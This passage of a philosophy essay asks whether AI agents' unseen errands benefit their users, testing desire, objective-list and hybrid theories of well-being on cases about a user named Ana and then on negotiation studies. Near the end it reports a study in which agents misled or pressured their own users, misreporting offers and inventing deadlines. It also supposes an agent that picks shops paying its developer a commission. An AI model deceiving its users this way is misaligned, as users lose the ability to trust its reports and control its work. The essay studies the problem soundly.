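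However, the desire to know explains less than it appears to. If the desires in Neighbour have the same strengths, Ana has 5 − 3 = 2 with the lifts. Without them, her hope is frustrated too and she still doesn't know how the old man is, so she has −5 − 3 = −8. The lifts make a difference of 10, just as they would if she had no wish to know. Forrester uses a similar comparison against Yu, with two copies of Parfit who both hope that the number of atoms is prime. Neither knows the answer, but only one gets what he hopes for. On Yu's theory, he is better off than the other by an amount that doesn't depend on how much either wants to know.

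So the hidden desire can explain why Ana doesn't seem to be doing especially well, but not why the lifts seem to make no difference to her. Yu concedes a related weakness in what the theory implies about a person who wants people to flourish centuries from now far more than she wants to know whether they will. If they do flourish, the theory implies that she benefits greatly, even though she will never learn of it. Yu does not claim to have solved the problem.

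Forrester also doubts that wanting to know is what matters. Suppose a dog wants its owner to be home, and the owner is home but hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its wish has come true. Yet it seems to be no better off until it finds the owner.

### Believing that a desire has come true

In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood argues that Parfit's desire for a stranger's recovery is remote because Parfit is unaware of the recovery, and that it doesn't matter whether the desire is about Parfit's own life. Heathwood first says that a person must be aware that the desire has come true, but he explains in a note that his official theory requires only belief. On that theory, a person benefits whenever she wants something and believes at the same time that it is so, and the benefit equals the strength of the desire. The belief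 may be false, as in his account of pleasure.

Heathwood (2005) states in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that if a person wants something but has no belief about whether she has got it, the outcome is neutral for her. The lifts, the refund and the birthday message therefore don't in themselves benefit Ana. The subscription doesn't harm her until she believes she is paying for something she doesn't want, or until she misses the money. A hedonist would reach the same verdicts, as Heathwood would expect, because he thinks the best forms of desire theory and hedonism are the same theory.

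The problem is that the theory no longer requires anyone to get what they want. Forrester objects that it would often be easier to benefit by acquiring a false belief than by changing the world. On this theory, a false message from Ana's agent that the shop had refunded $240 would do her as much good as the refund itself, at least until she needed the money. Most people drawn to desire theory would regard that as a cheat.

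### Wanting something, getting it and knowing it

Forrester's own view avoids that result by requiring that, at the same time, Ana wants *p*, *p* is true, and she is aware that her desire is fulfilled. Awareness here means conscious knowledge, so neither a false belief nor a lucky guess is enough. This is a strong version of the awareness requirement, the claim that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is fulfilled.

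In one of Forrester's arguments, twins Ann and Beth both want their town to refurbish a park. The town is doing so, but only Ann knows. Forrester thinks Ann is better off than Beth, and that only the awareness requirement can explain why. But Ann also enjoys knowing about the park, which most theories count as a benefit to her.

A better argument concerns someone whose desires have all come true but who believes that none of them has. She is miserable every day, and it would be absurd to tell her that her life is going perfectly. But an opponent can deny that the case is possible, since a miserable person has at least one unfulfilled desire, which is to stop being miserable.

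Forrester also points out that people would pay to avoid forgetting that their desires had come true. If knowing made no difference, we should be willing to forget for a dollar. This is a good point, although Yu can explain it by saying that knowing is one of the things we want.

Yu's objection to any awareness requirement starts with an example of two businessmen who want their families and colleagues to love and respect them. Neither has any belief about whether they do. One is loved and the other isn't. Yu thinks the loved man has the better life, which can't be true if a benefit requires awareness.

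Suppose that two users want their agents to act only in their interests, and neither has formed a view about whether they do. One agent does, while the other chooses shops that pay its developer a commission, though the prices are no higher. If the first user's life goes even slightly better than the second's, awareness isn't always necessary for a benefit. I find the awareness requirement convincing for remote desires, such as Ana's hope for her neighbour, but much less so for desires about how other people treat us. Someone who accepted both judgements would still need Parfit's blurry distinction between what belongs to a person's life and what doesn't.

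### Does Ana know enough if she knows that the agent handles her bills?

Delegation makes awareness harder to judge, because users often know about the arrangement without knowing about particular results. Ana knows that her agent handles her bills, but she has forgotten the $120 bill altogether, so she has no belief about that payment. On Heathwood's and Forrester's views, the payment therefore can't directly benefit her.

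But she may also have a more general desire for someone to keep her bills in order. If the agent does this reliably, she can know that this desire is fulfilled without seeing any particular payment. The benefit would come from the arrangement as a whole, so paying 40 bills would not give her 40 separate benefits of this kind.

How often Ana thinks about it also matters. In his dissertation, Heathwood counts only the beliefs and desires that are before a person's mind. Otherwise, he says, our lives would be getting better all the time because we want not to be hit by a falling meteor in the next three seconds and believe that we won't be. On this view, Ana's confidence in her agent benefits her only when the thought crosses her mind and pleases her, perhaps for a few seconds while she walks past the letterbox. Forrester's view has a similar implication, because it also requires conscious awareness.

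An earlier draft of *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds two conditions that apply fairly well to bank statements. The person must recognise the result under the same description under which she wanted it. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman but not Clark Kent, and she can know that she has kissed one without knowing that she has kissed the other. The person must also connect the thought that she wanted this with the thought that it has happened. If Ana saw a payment of $120 to a company whose name she didn't recognise, she would know about the payment without realising that it was for the electricity bill she wanted to pay on time.

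Ana may still not know that the arrangement is working. Forrester requires a suitable causal connection between the fact and the belief, and a general trust in software may not provide one. If the agent stopped paying in March, Ana would still believe in April that it was paying. Her belief in February was true, but she would have held it even if the payments had failed, so it looks more like luck than knowledge. An alert that reliably reached her whenever a payment failed would help even in months when none came, because its absence would be evidence that the payments had gone through.

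### Does it count if she no longer wants it?

Ana hoped that someone would look after the neighbour, but the agent may have acted on its stored record of that hope months later, when she may no longer have held it.

Heathwood describes a teenager, Ellie, who wants rock and roll at her fiftieth birthday party and goes on wanting it for decades. A month before the party, she finds she can't stand it anymore and prefers easy listening. If we add up desires by strength and duration, her friends should play rock and roll, even though she will have a miserable evening. That seems clearly wrong, and the natural remedy is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it comes true. Forrester agrees, and thinks that learning of the result after the desire has gone comes too late to benefit the person.

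Parfit suggested another solution, that many desires are conditional on our still having them. When Ana signed up for her $15 service, she presumably wanted it only for as long as she went on wanting it, so renewing it now fulfils no desire. Her hope for the neighbour was probably different. If someone had asked whether he should still get help after she had forgotten about him, she would surely have said yes. Heathwood replies that this doesn't solve the whole problem. The young Ellie might have insisted on rock and roll even if her tastes changed, and her friends should still ignore that wish.

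Lukas thinks past desires count. He imagines a man whose past desire to retire to Florida had a strength of 10, and whose present desire to live somewhere else has a strength of 1. If these were his only relevant desires, moving him to Florida would give him a net benefit of 9. Lukas accepts this sum but denies that anyone's life is so simple. A man who no longer wants to live in Florida probably wants a cooler climate or to be near his family, and moving him would frustrate those desires too. This reply works quite well for Subscription. Renewing the service may fulfil Ana's old wish to have it for years, but she now has other uses for the $180.

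A strict rule that the desire and the result must occur at the same time also creates problems. In an example from Lukas, he won a school ping-pong championship years ago, now suspects that someone rigged it in his favour, and hopes that it was fair. The rule would exclude this present desire about the past, though it seems to matter to him. In a survey chapter, Heathwood considers a compromise that ignores desires about the future but counts those about the present and the past. Under that compromise, if Ana came to care next year about how the old man had managed this winter, the lifts could fulfil a desire she really had.

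Ana may also still have the hope even though she has forgotten it. For Yu, someone wants something if she is disposed to be pleased at the thought of it or to act to bring it about. If Ana would be delighted to hear about the lifts, she still has the desire in this sense, though she hasn't thought of the neighbour for a year.

How long someone has held a desire may also matter. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell argues that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting and long-standing desires unless they adjust for stability, counting both a desire's average strength and its duration. With that adjustment, a passing wish Ana mentioned once on a gloomy afternoon would count for less than something she had wanted for years. An agent working from a stored note may be unable to tell whether the wish was passing or long-standing.

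### What does an instruction show about what the user wants?

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Deal with my bills." She may want the companies to get their money on time, or she may just want to stop thinking about bills. One way to tell is to imagine that the electricity company cancels her bill by mistake and never corrects it. If Ana would be just as content, she does not want to pay the bill for its own sake.

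Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is being disposed for some reason to try to get it, from wanting it in the fuller sense of finding it genuinely attractive. His survey chapter suggests that only genuine attraction may be relevant to well-being. An instruction is direct evidence only that the user wants something in the behavioural sense. People tell agents to renew insurance and file tax returns without finding either attractive, so on that view an agent could carry out every instruction perfectly and fulfil very few of the desires relevant to its user's well-being.

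If Ana's underlying desire is to avoid thinking about bills, the unseen payment served her quite well. Without it, the late notice would have made her think about one for an evening. A message announcing the payment would also have made her think about the bill, which she had delegated to avoid doing.

On Forrester's view, Ana can benefit from not thinking about bills only if she is aware that she isn't thinking about them, and she can hardly be aware of that without thinking about them. She might enjoy a general sense of having a free evening, but that would satisfy a different desire. The unrestricted theory avoids this problem because it allows her to benefit without noticing. I think this counts against requiring awareness in every case, since being able to forget about a task is one of the main reasons people hand it over.

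Other instructions leave more room for mistakes. If Ana tells her agent, "Make sure my brother gets a birthday message," she might want him to feel remembered, or to avoid an argument, or to remember him herself but not trust her memory. The agent would send the same message in all three cases, but how much it benefits Ana depends on which of these she wanted.

### Can an agent fulfil a desire that the user never formed?

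OpenAI's dots look for work without being asked, so they may act on preferences that nobody has stated. Suppose an agent notices that Ana reads a lot about climate change and moves her to a greener electricity tariff at the same price, and she never finds out.

If Ana already cares about this and would have chosen the tariff if asked, the agent has fulfilled a desire she never expressed. Lukas counts such background desires, so on his theory she benefits. If she reads the articles only for her job and has no such preference, the agent has not fulfilled any desire of hers, however reasonable the inference was.

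Some desire theorists count what a fully informed person would want, partly because people often want things that turn out to be bad for them. On this view, the tariff might benefit Ana because she would want it if she knew all the facts. Heathwood's survey chapter quotes an objection from James Griffin, who says that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would love it after learning to appreciate its taste. As he is now, he doesn't like it. An agent that bought what a fully informed Ana would choose might likewise do the actual Ana no favour.

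People can also come to want something as they receive it. Heathwood was writing about well-being when his wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders. He hadn't wanted a massage, but as soon as he felt it, he wanted it to continue. An agent could please Ana in the same way with a good surprise. But a result she never sees or feels can't create a new desire in her, so it can benefit her only by fulfilling one she already has.

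If satisfying any desire is good for a person, an agent could benefit Ana by giving her new desires and then fulfilling them. Parfit imagines someone who offers to make your life better by addicting you to a drug. Every morning you will have a very strong desire for an injection, which is neither pleasant nor painful, and there will always be plenty of the drug. If we simply add up fulfilled desires, you gain enormously, but hardly anyone would accept the offer.

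Parfit concludes that we should look at what people want for their lives as a whole, or for large parts of them. Suppose Ana accepts many small suggestions and an agent carries them out. On that view, they would not make her life better overall if, on reflection, she would prefer a life with fewer of them. Heathwood objects that some people never form preferences this broad, and that it would be strange if nothing could benefit them.

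### The six cases under each theory

The verdicts below assume that Ana still wants one thing for its own sake in each case: to pay her debts on time (Bill), to get back what shops owe her (Refund), to be free of theft (Watch), for someone to look after the old man (Neighbour), for her brother to feel remembered (Birthday), and not to pay for things she doesn't use (Subscription). They exclude later effects, such as Ana spending the $35 on something she wants and enjoys, which would benefit her on all five theories.

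Watch needs a further explanation because nobody steals from Ana with or without the agent, so her desire to be free of theft is satisfied either way. The agent can help her only by changing what she believes or knows. On Heathwood's view, it helps if it makes her more confident that she is safe. On Forrester's view, it helps only if it turns a hope into knowledge, which a broken monitor cannot do.

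| Case | All desires count (Lukas) | Only desires about her own life (Parfit) | All desires, including the desire to know (Yu) | Believed fulfilment (Heathwood) | Desire, fulfilment and awareness together (Forrester) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit, with little offset if she doesn't care to know | No effect | No benefit |
| Refund | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit, partly offset | No effect | No benefit |
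| Watch | No difference | No difference | Benefit if she wants to know she is safe and now does | Benefit when she thinks of it | Benefit if she now knows she is safe |
| Neighbour | Small benefit | No benefit | Small benefit, partly offset | No effect | No benefit |
| Birthday | Benefit | Unclear | Benefit, partly offset | No effect | No benefit |
| Subscription | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm until she notices | Open, since the requirement concerns benefits |

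## Which benefits require the user's own effort or attention?

An objective-list theorist asks whether Ana's life contains more of the goods on the list, regardless of what she wants. Besides knowledge, friendship and achievement, a list might include health, security or autonomy. An agent can supply some of these while Ana is asleep, but others seem to require her to take part.

### Health, security and knowledge

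Health is the easiest benefit for an agent to provide without the user noticing. Suppose the agent sees that a new prescription may interact badly with a medicine Ana already takes, and asks the pharmacy to check. The pharmacist substitutes another tablet, and Ana takes it without reading the label. She is healthier than she would have been, whether or not she knows why.

Lukas's theory and the Success Theory that Parfit describes both imply that the monitoring in Watch makes no difference to Ana. But security can mean protection against thefts that might have happened, and Ana had that protection all year. If security in this sense belongs on the list of goods, the monitoring benefited her, and a broken monitor would not have.

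A sceptic will say that protection is good only for what it prevents. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, puts freedom from danger, along with nutrition and education, under "material welfare", meaning the conditions in which a person lives. He points out that one person can have a much better life than another in equally good conditions. That doesn't settle whether safety is good in itself, so the verdict on Watch depends on whether safety belongs on the list of things that are, and list theorists can reasonably disagree about that.

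Knowledge is different, because the log can contain facts about Ana's affairs that she doesn't know. Few people would think her life poorer for not knowing the date of a payment, but ceasing to understand her own finances would be a more serious loss. *Agentivism* (2026), which presents a theory of learning with AI, argues that delegation can preserve learning if the learner still frames the problem, sets the criteria and decides what counts as good evidence, but undermines it if she mainly accepts fluent answers.

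The theory concerns learners, but it applies fairly naturally to someone choosing a mortgage. If Ana decides how much risk she can bear and questions the agent's comparison, she will learn something even though the agent does the arithmetic. If she takes the first recommendation, she may get an equally good mortgage but understand no more than before.

### Reaching a goal by one's own efforts

The philosopher Simon Keller argues that achieving a goal benefits a person in itself, in addition to whatever the result is worth to her. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, explains that a goal, unlike a desire, is something a person intends to bring about through her own efforts. To achieve it, her efforts must help to produce the result. Portmore imagines someone who starts a company to get rich, but the company goes bankrupt, and then a rich uncle dies and leaves him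 millions. He has the money he was striving for, but he hasn't achieved his goal because the money didn't come from his efforts.

This account divides the value of success into the value of the result, the value of the activity, and the value of having achieved the result by that activity. In Refund, the $240 is worth as much to Ana as any other $240 she happened to receive. The other two parts are missing because she did nothing to get it. The refund would still be a windfall if she had spent three evenings writing to the shop and the agent had then recovered the money without using anything she wrote.

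A desire theorist like Lukas counts Refund as a benefit in itself if Ana wants, for its own sake, to get back what shops owe her. Keller's argument gives no reason to count either Refund or the payment in Bill as a benefit in itself. The $35 and the $240 may still lead to things that are good for Ana.

Keller also holds that an achievement benefits a person more if she put more productive effort into it. Portmore illustrates the appeal of this idea with two men who want the same thing equally badly. Each has good reason to think he must press a button to get it, Abe just once and Bert for an hour a day for a year. Success seems to matter more for Bert. Portmore thinks this is because Bert has sacrificed more, not because he has worked harder. The dispute makes little difference for most errands, since people use agents to avoid both effort and sacrifice.

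Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but reaching the summit by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, a man with one arm in Bradford's example, though it isn't for most people. Paying a bill on time might be an achievement for someone with severe depression, and an agent that always paid the bill first would take that achievement away.

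Bradford thinks achievements are good because they exercise the will and the power of reason, two capacities characteristic of human beings. She admits that washing clothes by hand would then count as an achievement, but replies that most people have more valuable ones to pursue, such as raising a family. This is also a good reason to delegate chores, as long as the user has something better to do.

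Approving an agent's actions is unlikely to count as an achievement by Bradford's standard, however often a user does it. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) explains that in her book only effort above a certain intensity contributes to difficulty, so tapping an "approve" button two thousand times isn't difficult. Her standard also requires competence, which depends on having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the result, and Ana knows almost nothing about how her general permission led to a refund.

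### Achievement gaps

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) assess automated workplaces by how valuable the output is, how much the person contributed to causing it, how much effort, time or attention she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. They argue that automation can reduce the first three, leaving an "achievement gap" where people used to have a chance to achieve something. A worker who now maintains the machine that does her old job is like a member of a touring musician's road crew, who makes the performance possible but doesn't perform.

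Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people might find achievement outside work instead, in hobbies, sport or family projects, but add that automation could open gaps there too. This is a practical worry with personal agents, because they do much of their work in homes and families. Big Think reports Nyholm's more recent view that generative AI is already opening a "meaning gap", as people outsource activities they found meaningful and nothing equivalent replaces them.

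One reply is that choosing and directing can themselves be achievements. Danaher and Nyholm largely accept this for engineers who design a car and leave machines to build it. Suppose Ana organises a family reunion. She finds a place her grandmother can reach, persuades two cousins who haven't spoken for years to come, and works out who can share a room. Her agent books thirty train tickets, which she never looks at. The reunion is still her achievement, and the unseen bookings are part of it, much as an architect can take credit for a building without seeing every brick.

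If Ana had only typed "organise a family reunion" and then turned up, she could take much less credit. Danaher and Nyholm make a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They argue that its designers were not responsible in any meaningful sense for its particular winning moves, because it had learned strategies that surprised them. A user who gives an agent only a goal is in much the same position as those designers.

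Von Kriegstein argues in *Succeeding Competently* that a person reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts as she does for that reason. A careful delegator could meet this condition more easily than Bradford's. Ana would meet it if she compared several agents and chose one that reliably paid bills. But competence alone isn't enough for an achievement if the whole task took ten minutes and little thought.

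A fair objection to making effort so important is that gifted people may achieve great things easily. Von Kriegstein points out in a review that, on Bradford's view, an Olympic gold medal may be no more of an achievement for the swimmer Michael Phelps than a slow mile is for a child. Danaher and Nyholm likewise allow that Mozart's operas might be great achievements even if he composed them easily. Someone with a gift for directing agents might therefore achieve a great deal with little effort, though she would still need to supply the skill herself.

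Delegation can also free time for other achievements. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, calls this an "achievement swap". His examples come from paid work. An economist told him that statistical software had taken over difficult, tedious calculations, so economists now spent far more time on the conceptual work of building models. Scripter also describes "achievement spread", in which automating part of a task lets less skilled people accomplish more. For example, a rural doctor with a good diagnostic program might save patients she would otherwise have lost.

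Similarly, an agent that handled the forms at home might let a carer with little free time start a support group. But Scripter leaves open how often such gains will outweigh the losses, because that is an empirical question. In Bill and Refund, the agent saved Ana a few minutes at most, which left her little time for anything else. Over a year of errands, the agent might save her a hundred hours, and an objective-list theorist would need to know what she did with them.

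### The birthday message

In Birthday, the message pleases Ana's brother, which is good for him. If Ana wants him to feel remembered, an unrestricted desire theory implies that this is good for her too. The message less clearly serves their friendship, because friendship consists partly in having another person in mind, and the agent can't do that for Ana.

Scanlon thinks a person whose happiness depends on false friends has a worse life than someone who is equally happy with true ones. Ana presumably loves her brother, so she is not a false friend, but his pleasure depends partly on the false belief that she thought of him that morning. If she had remembered his birthday while ill in bed and asked the agent to send something, his belief would have been close enough to the truth.

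Suppose the agent had instead reminded Ana at breakfast. She might have written two clumsy lines, and she would have spent a minute or so thinking about her brother. If the agent had drafted the message and she had read it, changed a joke and sent it, she would also have taken some part. Full automation saves her perhaps two minutes, but much of the value of a birthday message comes from the sender spending that time on it.

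In many families, one spouse buys all the cards and signs both names, but relatives usually know this, and the spouse who writes the card is part of the family. Ana's brother doesn't know about the agent. If she told him, she would no longer be deceiving him, but next year's message would probably please him less.

A message that Ana didn't write could still indirectly help her friendship with her brother. He might ring to thank her, and they might talk for an hour. That conversation would be a real part of their friendship, and it might not have happened without the agent. This is a considerable benefit for someone who regularly forgets the people she loves.

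The benefit disappears if Ana never takes part. Her brother could have an agent too, and the two agents could exchange affectionate messages for ten years without either sibling reading them. Both logs would look like records of a close relationship, but there would be hardly any friendship left to benefit either sibling.

Failing to read a reply can do more damage than failing to write the message. Suppose Ana's brother answers that he is having a hospital scan on Thursday, and the agent responds without Ana reading his message. When she speaks to him on Sunday, she doesn't ask about the scan. He believes she knows about it, so he will naturally think she doesn't care. The agent has made their relationship worse, even though each of its messages was considerate.

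Bradford counts flourishing relationships as achievements because they are difficult to cultivate, which gives another reason to doubt that Ana can leave the work to an agent. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley, 2013) describes a different theory that supports the same doubt. On this theory, people benefit from realising the goals, activities and relationships they strongly identify with, and a good life must be active and engaged. A chapter Raibley later co-wrote describes well-being as realising one's values through one's own agency, according to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*. If being a good sister is central to how Ana sees herself, she doesn't become one through a message from her agent.

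*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that relationships between people at work may weaken as they delegate more through AI agents. This is a prediction about organisations, not a measurement of families, but the mechanism would be much the same at home because fewer exchanges would involve two people.

### Handing over a task and keeping control

Scripter thinks that warehouse workers who must follow an algorithm's route have lost more autonomy than achievement. Autonomy here means running one's life according to one's own judgement. A personal agent can both increase and reduce it.

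Handing over a task is a choice. Ana has decided not to spend her evenings on bills, and an agent that made her review every payment would partly overrule that decision. People also choose which tasks to keep doing themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cared about the experience of taking part in some activities, as well as about trust and money.

In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker defines agency as the ability to take effective means to one's ends. Delegation can increase agency in this sense, because giving an AI high-level goals often works better than micromanaging it. But as AI takes over more of a person's reasoning, it becomes unclear whether her judgements are still her own. The speaker calls this "autocomplete for life" and considers it a loss of autonomy.

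In Subscription, the agent keeps carrying out a decision that Ana no longer agrees with. Lukas's theory and the Success Theory already count this as a harm. Someone who puts autonomy on the list can object to more than the wasted $180. Suppose the agent also chooses Ana's newspapers, charities and holidays, and by luck always picks what she would have picked. She gets what she wants, but she has decided very little about her own life.

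For a year or two of routine bills, Ana seems to remain in control as long as she can open the log and change her instructions. People who employ an accountant don't lose their autonomy by failing to check every sum. But her ability to take control can fade if she never uses it. After ten years, she might not know which companies she pays, what a normal electricity bill looks like, or how to manage if the developer closed the service. She could still open the log, but she might not understand enough to make a decision. Looking over her affairs occasionally could therefore be good for her even if she found no mistakes.

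### Does the aim have to be worth pursuing?

Keller does not restrict which goals count. If Ana spends every weekend reclaiming tiny sums from shops, her success benefits her in one respect, even if the project is foolish. As Portmore explains, Scanlon holds that success in an aim contributes to well-being only if the aim is rational. If Ana has no good reason to spend her weekends this way, an agent that took over the project would deprive her of something valuable on Keller's view but not on Scanlon's.

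Scanlon's lecture suggests why he gives desires so little weight. He thinks that wanting something is hardly ever our reason for pursuing it, and that we usually see the reason in whatever makes it worth wanting. Some of his examples also bear on Neighbour. If he wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, his life doesn't go better because it does. It might if he were an astronomer who had devoted his career to a theory that the discovery would confirm. And if he merely admires a woman and hopes she will succeed in her struggles, her success doesn't affect the quality of his life.

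Ana's hope for her neighbour is like that admiration, so on this view the lifts don't benefit her, but Lukas would count them as a small benefit. Suppose instead that Ana had driven the old man to his appointments every Tuesday for two years, then broke her wrist and asked the agent to find other drivers. The lifts would continue a worthwhile project she had put a lot of effort into. Their success could plausibly make her life go better even if she never heard how they went, though Forrester's awareness requirement would rule this out.

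A list of what is good for a person could also include leaving a mark on the world, which Portmore separates from achievement. He argues that Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin left an enormous mark but was a windfall rather than an achievement. Bradford disagrees, because she thinks an achievement can involve a good deal of luck. If leaving a mark is good for a person, even Ana's original remark might have been good for her, since it led to months of lifts. But the view Portmore describes concerns significant marks, and hers would be very small.

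Scanlon argues that people seldom need the idea of their own well-being when they decide what to do, though it matters more to a benefactor acting for someone else. He would probably think it odd to dwell on what Ana gains. She would say the agent should arrange the lifts because of the old man's appointments. But a developer who wants agents to benefit their users is in the benefactor's position, and can't so easily avoid asking what those users gain.

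### Goods that the user must enjoy or endorse

Hybrid theories try to answer the objection that an objective list can include things a person doesn't care about. According to Kelley, the idea behind many of them is the alienation constraint, that nothing can be good for a person in itself if she is alienated from it. Philosophers commonly take this to mean that she must have some favourable attitude towards it. On a hybrid theory, friendship or knowledge benefits Ana only if she enjoys it, or at least endorses it. Such theories are hard to formulate precisely. In a dissertation, Fanciullo sets out three failed formulations of "enjoying the good" before turning to two more.

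If enjoyment is necessary, Ana must enjoy the good itself, but she needn't know how she came to have it. She can enjoy being healthy without knowing that the agent queried her prescription. In Watch, assuming that security is on the list, she benefits while her monitor works and she takes comfort in it. If the monitor is broken, she lacks the combined good because she isn't secure, although her comfort might still count as a pleasure. She also lacks it if the monitor works but she has forgotten it exists, because she then takes no comfort in it. A hybrid theorist, unlike a hedonist, can therefore say that a working monitor did more for Ana than a broken one, even in a year without fraud.

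Endorsement is an easier requirement for unseen tasks to meet, because people can approve of something without thinking about it at the time. Ana approves of being safe from fraud even when she has forgotten the monitor. The conclusions about Bill and Refund don't change, since approving of money can't make it one of the goods on the list.

Whether Ana benefits in Birthday depends on what exactly she endorses. She values being close to her brother, but she might be uncomfortable if she learned that an agent had written to him in her name. If endorsement requires only that she would approve on finding out, some unseen results will meet the requirement, though this one may not. If she must actually have approved of the result, she has to hear about it first, which is close to the awareness requirement that some desire theorists accept. Her permission to handle messages doesn't show that she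 endorsed this result, because she may not have been thinking of her brother when she gave it.

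## Can people tell when unseen work has served them badly?

Ana can object to the birthday message only if she finds out about it, and the same is true of a bad deal. People usually discover poor service by comparing, as when a friend paid less for the same flight or a second plumber gives a lower quote. Someone who leaves the searching, haggling and paying to an agent makes fewer of these comparisons because she no longer sees the prices.

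### A market in which agents did all the trading

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing yet to a direct test. In December 2025, the company set up a market at its San Francisco office where 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, could trade their own belongings. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking the employees for advice or approval. Anthropic says it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

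The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

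People were randomly assigned a model in the mixed runs, so Anthropic could estimate how much money the weaker one cost them. It compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying it. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, the same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

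Participants hardly seemed to notice any of this. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. They also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

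Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the ranking is weak evidence for that. In a group of 28, at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Both mixed runs were simulations, so people were judging hypothetical deals and nobody lost money by having Haiku.

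But the participants also had more information than ordinary users do. Before the survey, Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs, without telling them which models had represented them. The owner of the bicycle could therefore compare $38 with $65, while the user of a weak agent in a real market would see at most the $38. If people given four results side by side show no clear preference for the better agent, a user who sees one result, or none, is unlikely to do better.

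Whether people notice a mistake also depends on what kind it is. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he could hardly miss when he collected it. People can recognise a useless purchase because they know what they have at home. To recognise a poor price, they would have to know what else was on offer, and it is their agent that has that information.

Participants could also have been wrong about how much influence they had. Those who told their agents to bargain hard sold their items for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews, and they paid no less for what they bought. A user who gives such an instruction and never sees a negotiation may keep believing it works.

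### When a loss that nobody notices is a harm

Suppose the bicycle's owner had used Haiku to sell it in a real market, received $38, and thought the price fair. She would have $27 less than if she had used Opus. A hedonist would count this as a harm only if the $27 would have paid for something she enjoyed. Telling her about the loss might annoy her and wouldn't get the money back, so a hedonist could consider the news worse for her than the loss, unless it led her to choose a better agent next time.

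On a desire theory, the answer depends on what the bicycle's owner wanted from the sale. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice to his colleagues and not to haggle, because he hoped to help people take up new hobbies. A low price might not have been a loss for him. But if the bicycle's owner wanted a good price for its own sake, Lukas's unrestricted theory and Parfit's Success Theory both count the sale as a harm to her. On Heathwood's theory, her false belief that she got a good price would benefit her, but on Forrester's it wouldn't.

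To a list theorist, the $27 matters only for what it would have brought her. She is also mistaken about her own dealings, which is a small loss of knowledge. If this happens every month, the loss of autonomy may be more serious. She chose this agent and can dismiss it, but that freedom is of little use if she can't detect the failing that would make her want to dismiss it.

The buyer kept the $27, and he may have benefited as much as the seller was harmed. Much of what a stronger agent gains by haggling comes from the other side, so the price differences in Project Deal are better evidence of who gained than of how much good the agents did. The two extra deals per person are a better sign of benefit, since each presumably moved an item to someone who wanted it more.

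### Does it help to stay involved?

Users could watch the agent as it works, but two negotiation experiments give mixed evidence on whether this helps. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that made the moves itself.

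Players liked the adviser best, with 44% naming it their favourite against 19% for the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when players could use the delegate. With the adviser and the coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's proposals, and the offers they made instead created less value. There was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the individual who did it, and a game played for chips isn't much like household errands. Still, players who chose by preference would mostly have passed over the arrangement under which their groups did best, so people can also fail to recognise when they are served well.

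Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven games and eight AI models. They compared an agent that had only written instructions with one whose user, played by a language model, stayed available throughout. Sides with an involved user won payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain disappeared when the user merely replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you", but about half of it remained when the user answered questions at the start and then withdrew. A good part of the benefit of involvement can therefore come from a proper briefing before the user withdraws.

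Involvement also brought a new problem, because the agent misled or pressured its own user in 14.3% of the games with a user present. It might report an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48, or say that a deal would close within two minutes in a game without a time limit. This behaviour was unrelated to the payout, so a user couldn't infer from a good result that her agent had been honest. Real people might catch more or fewer of these false statements than simulated users. Either way, reading the agent's messages is a poor safeguard if some of them are false.

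### Agents that overstate their chances

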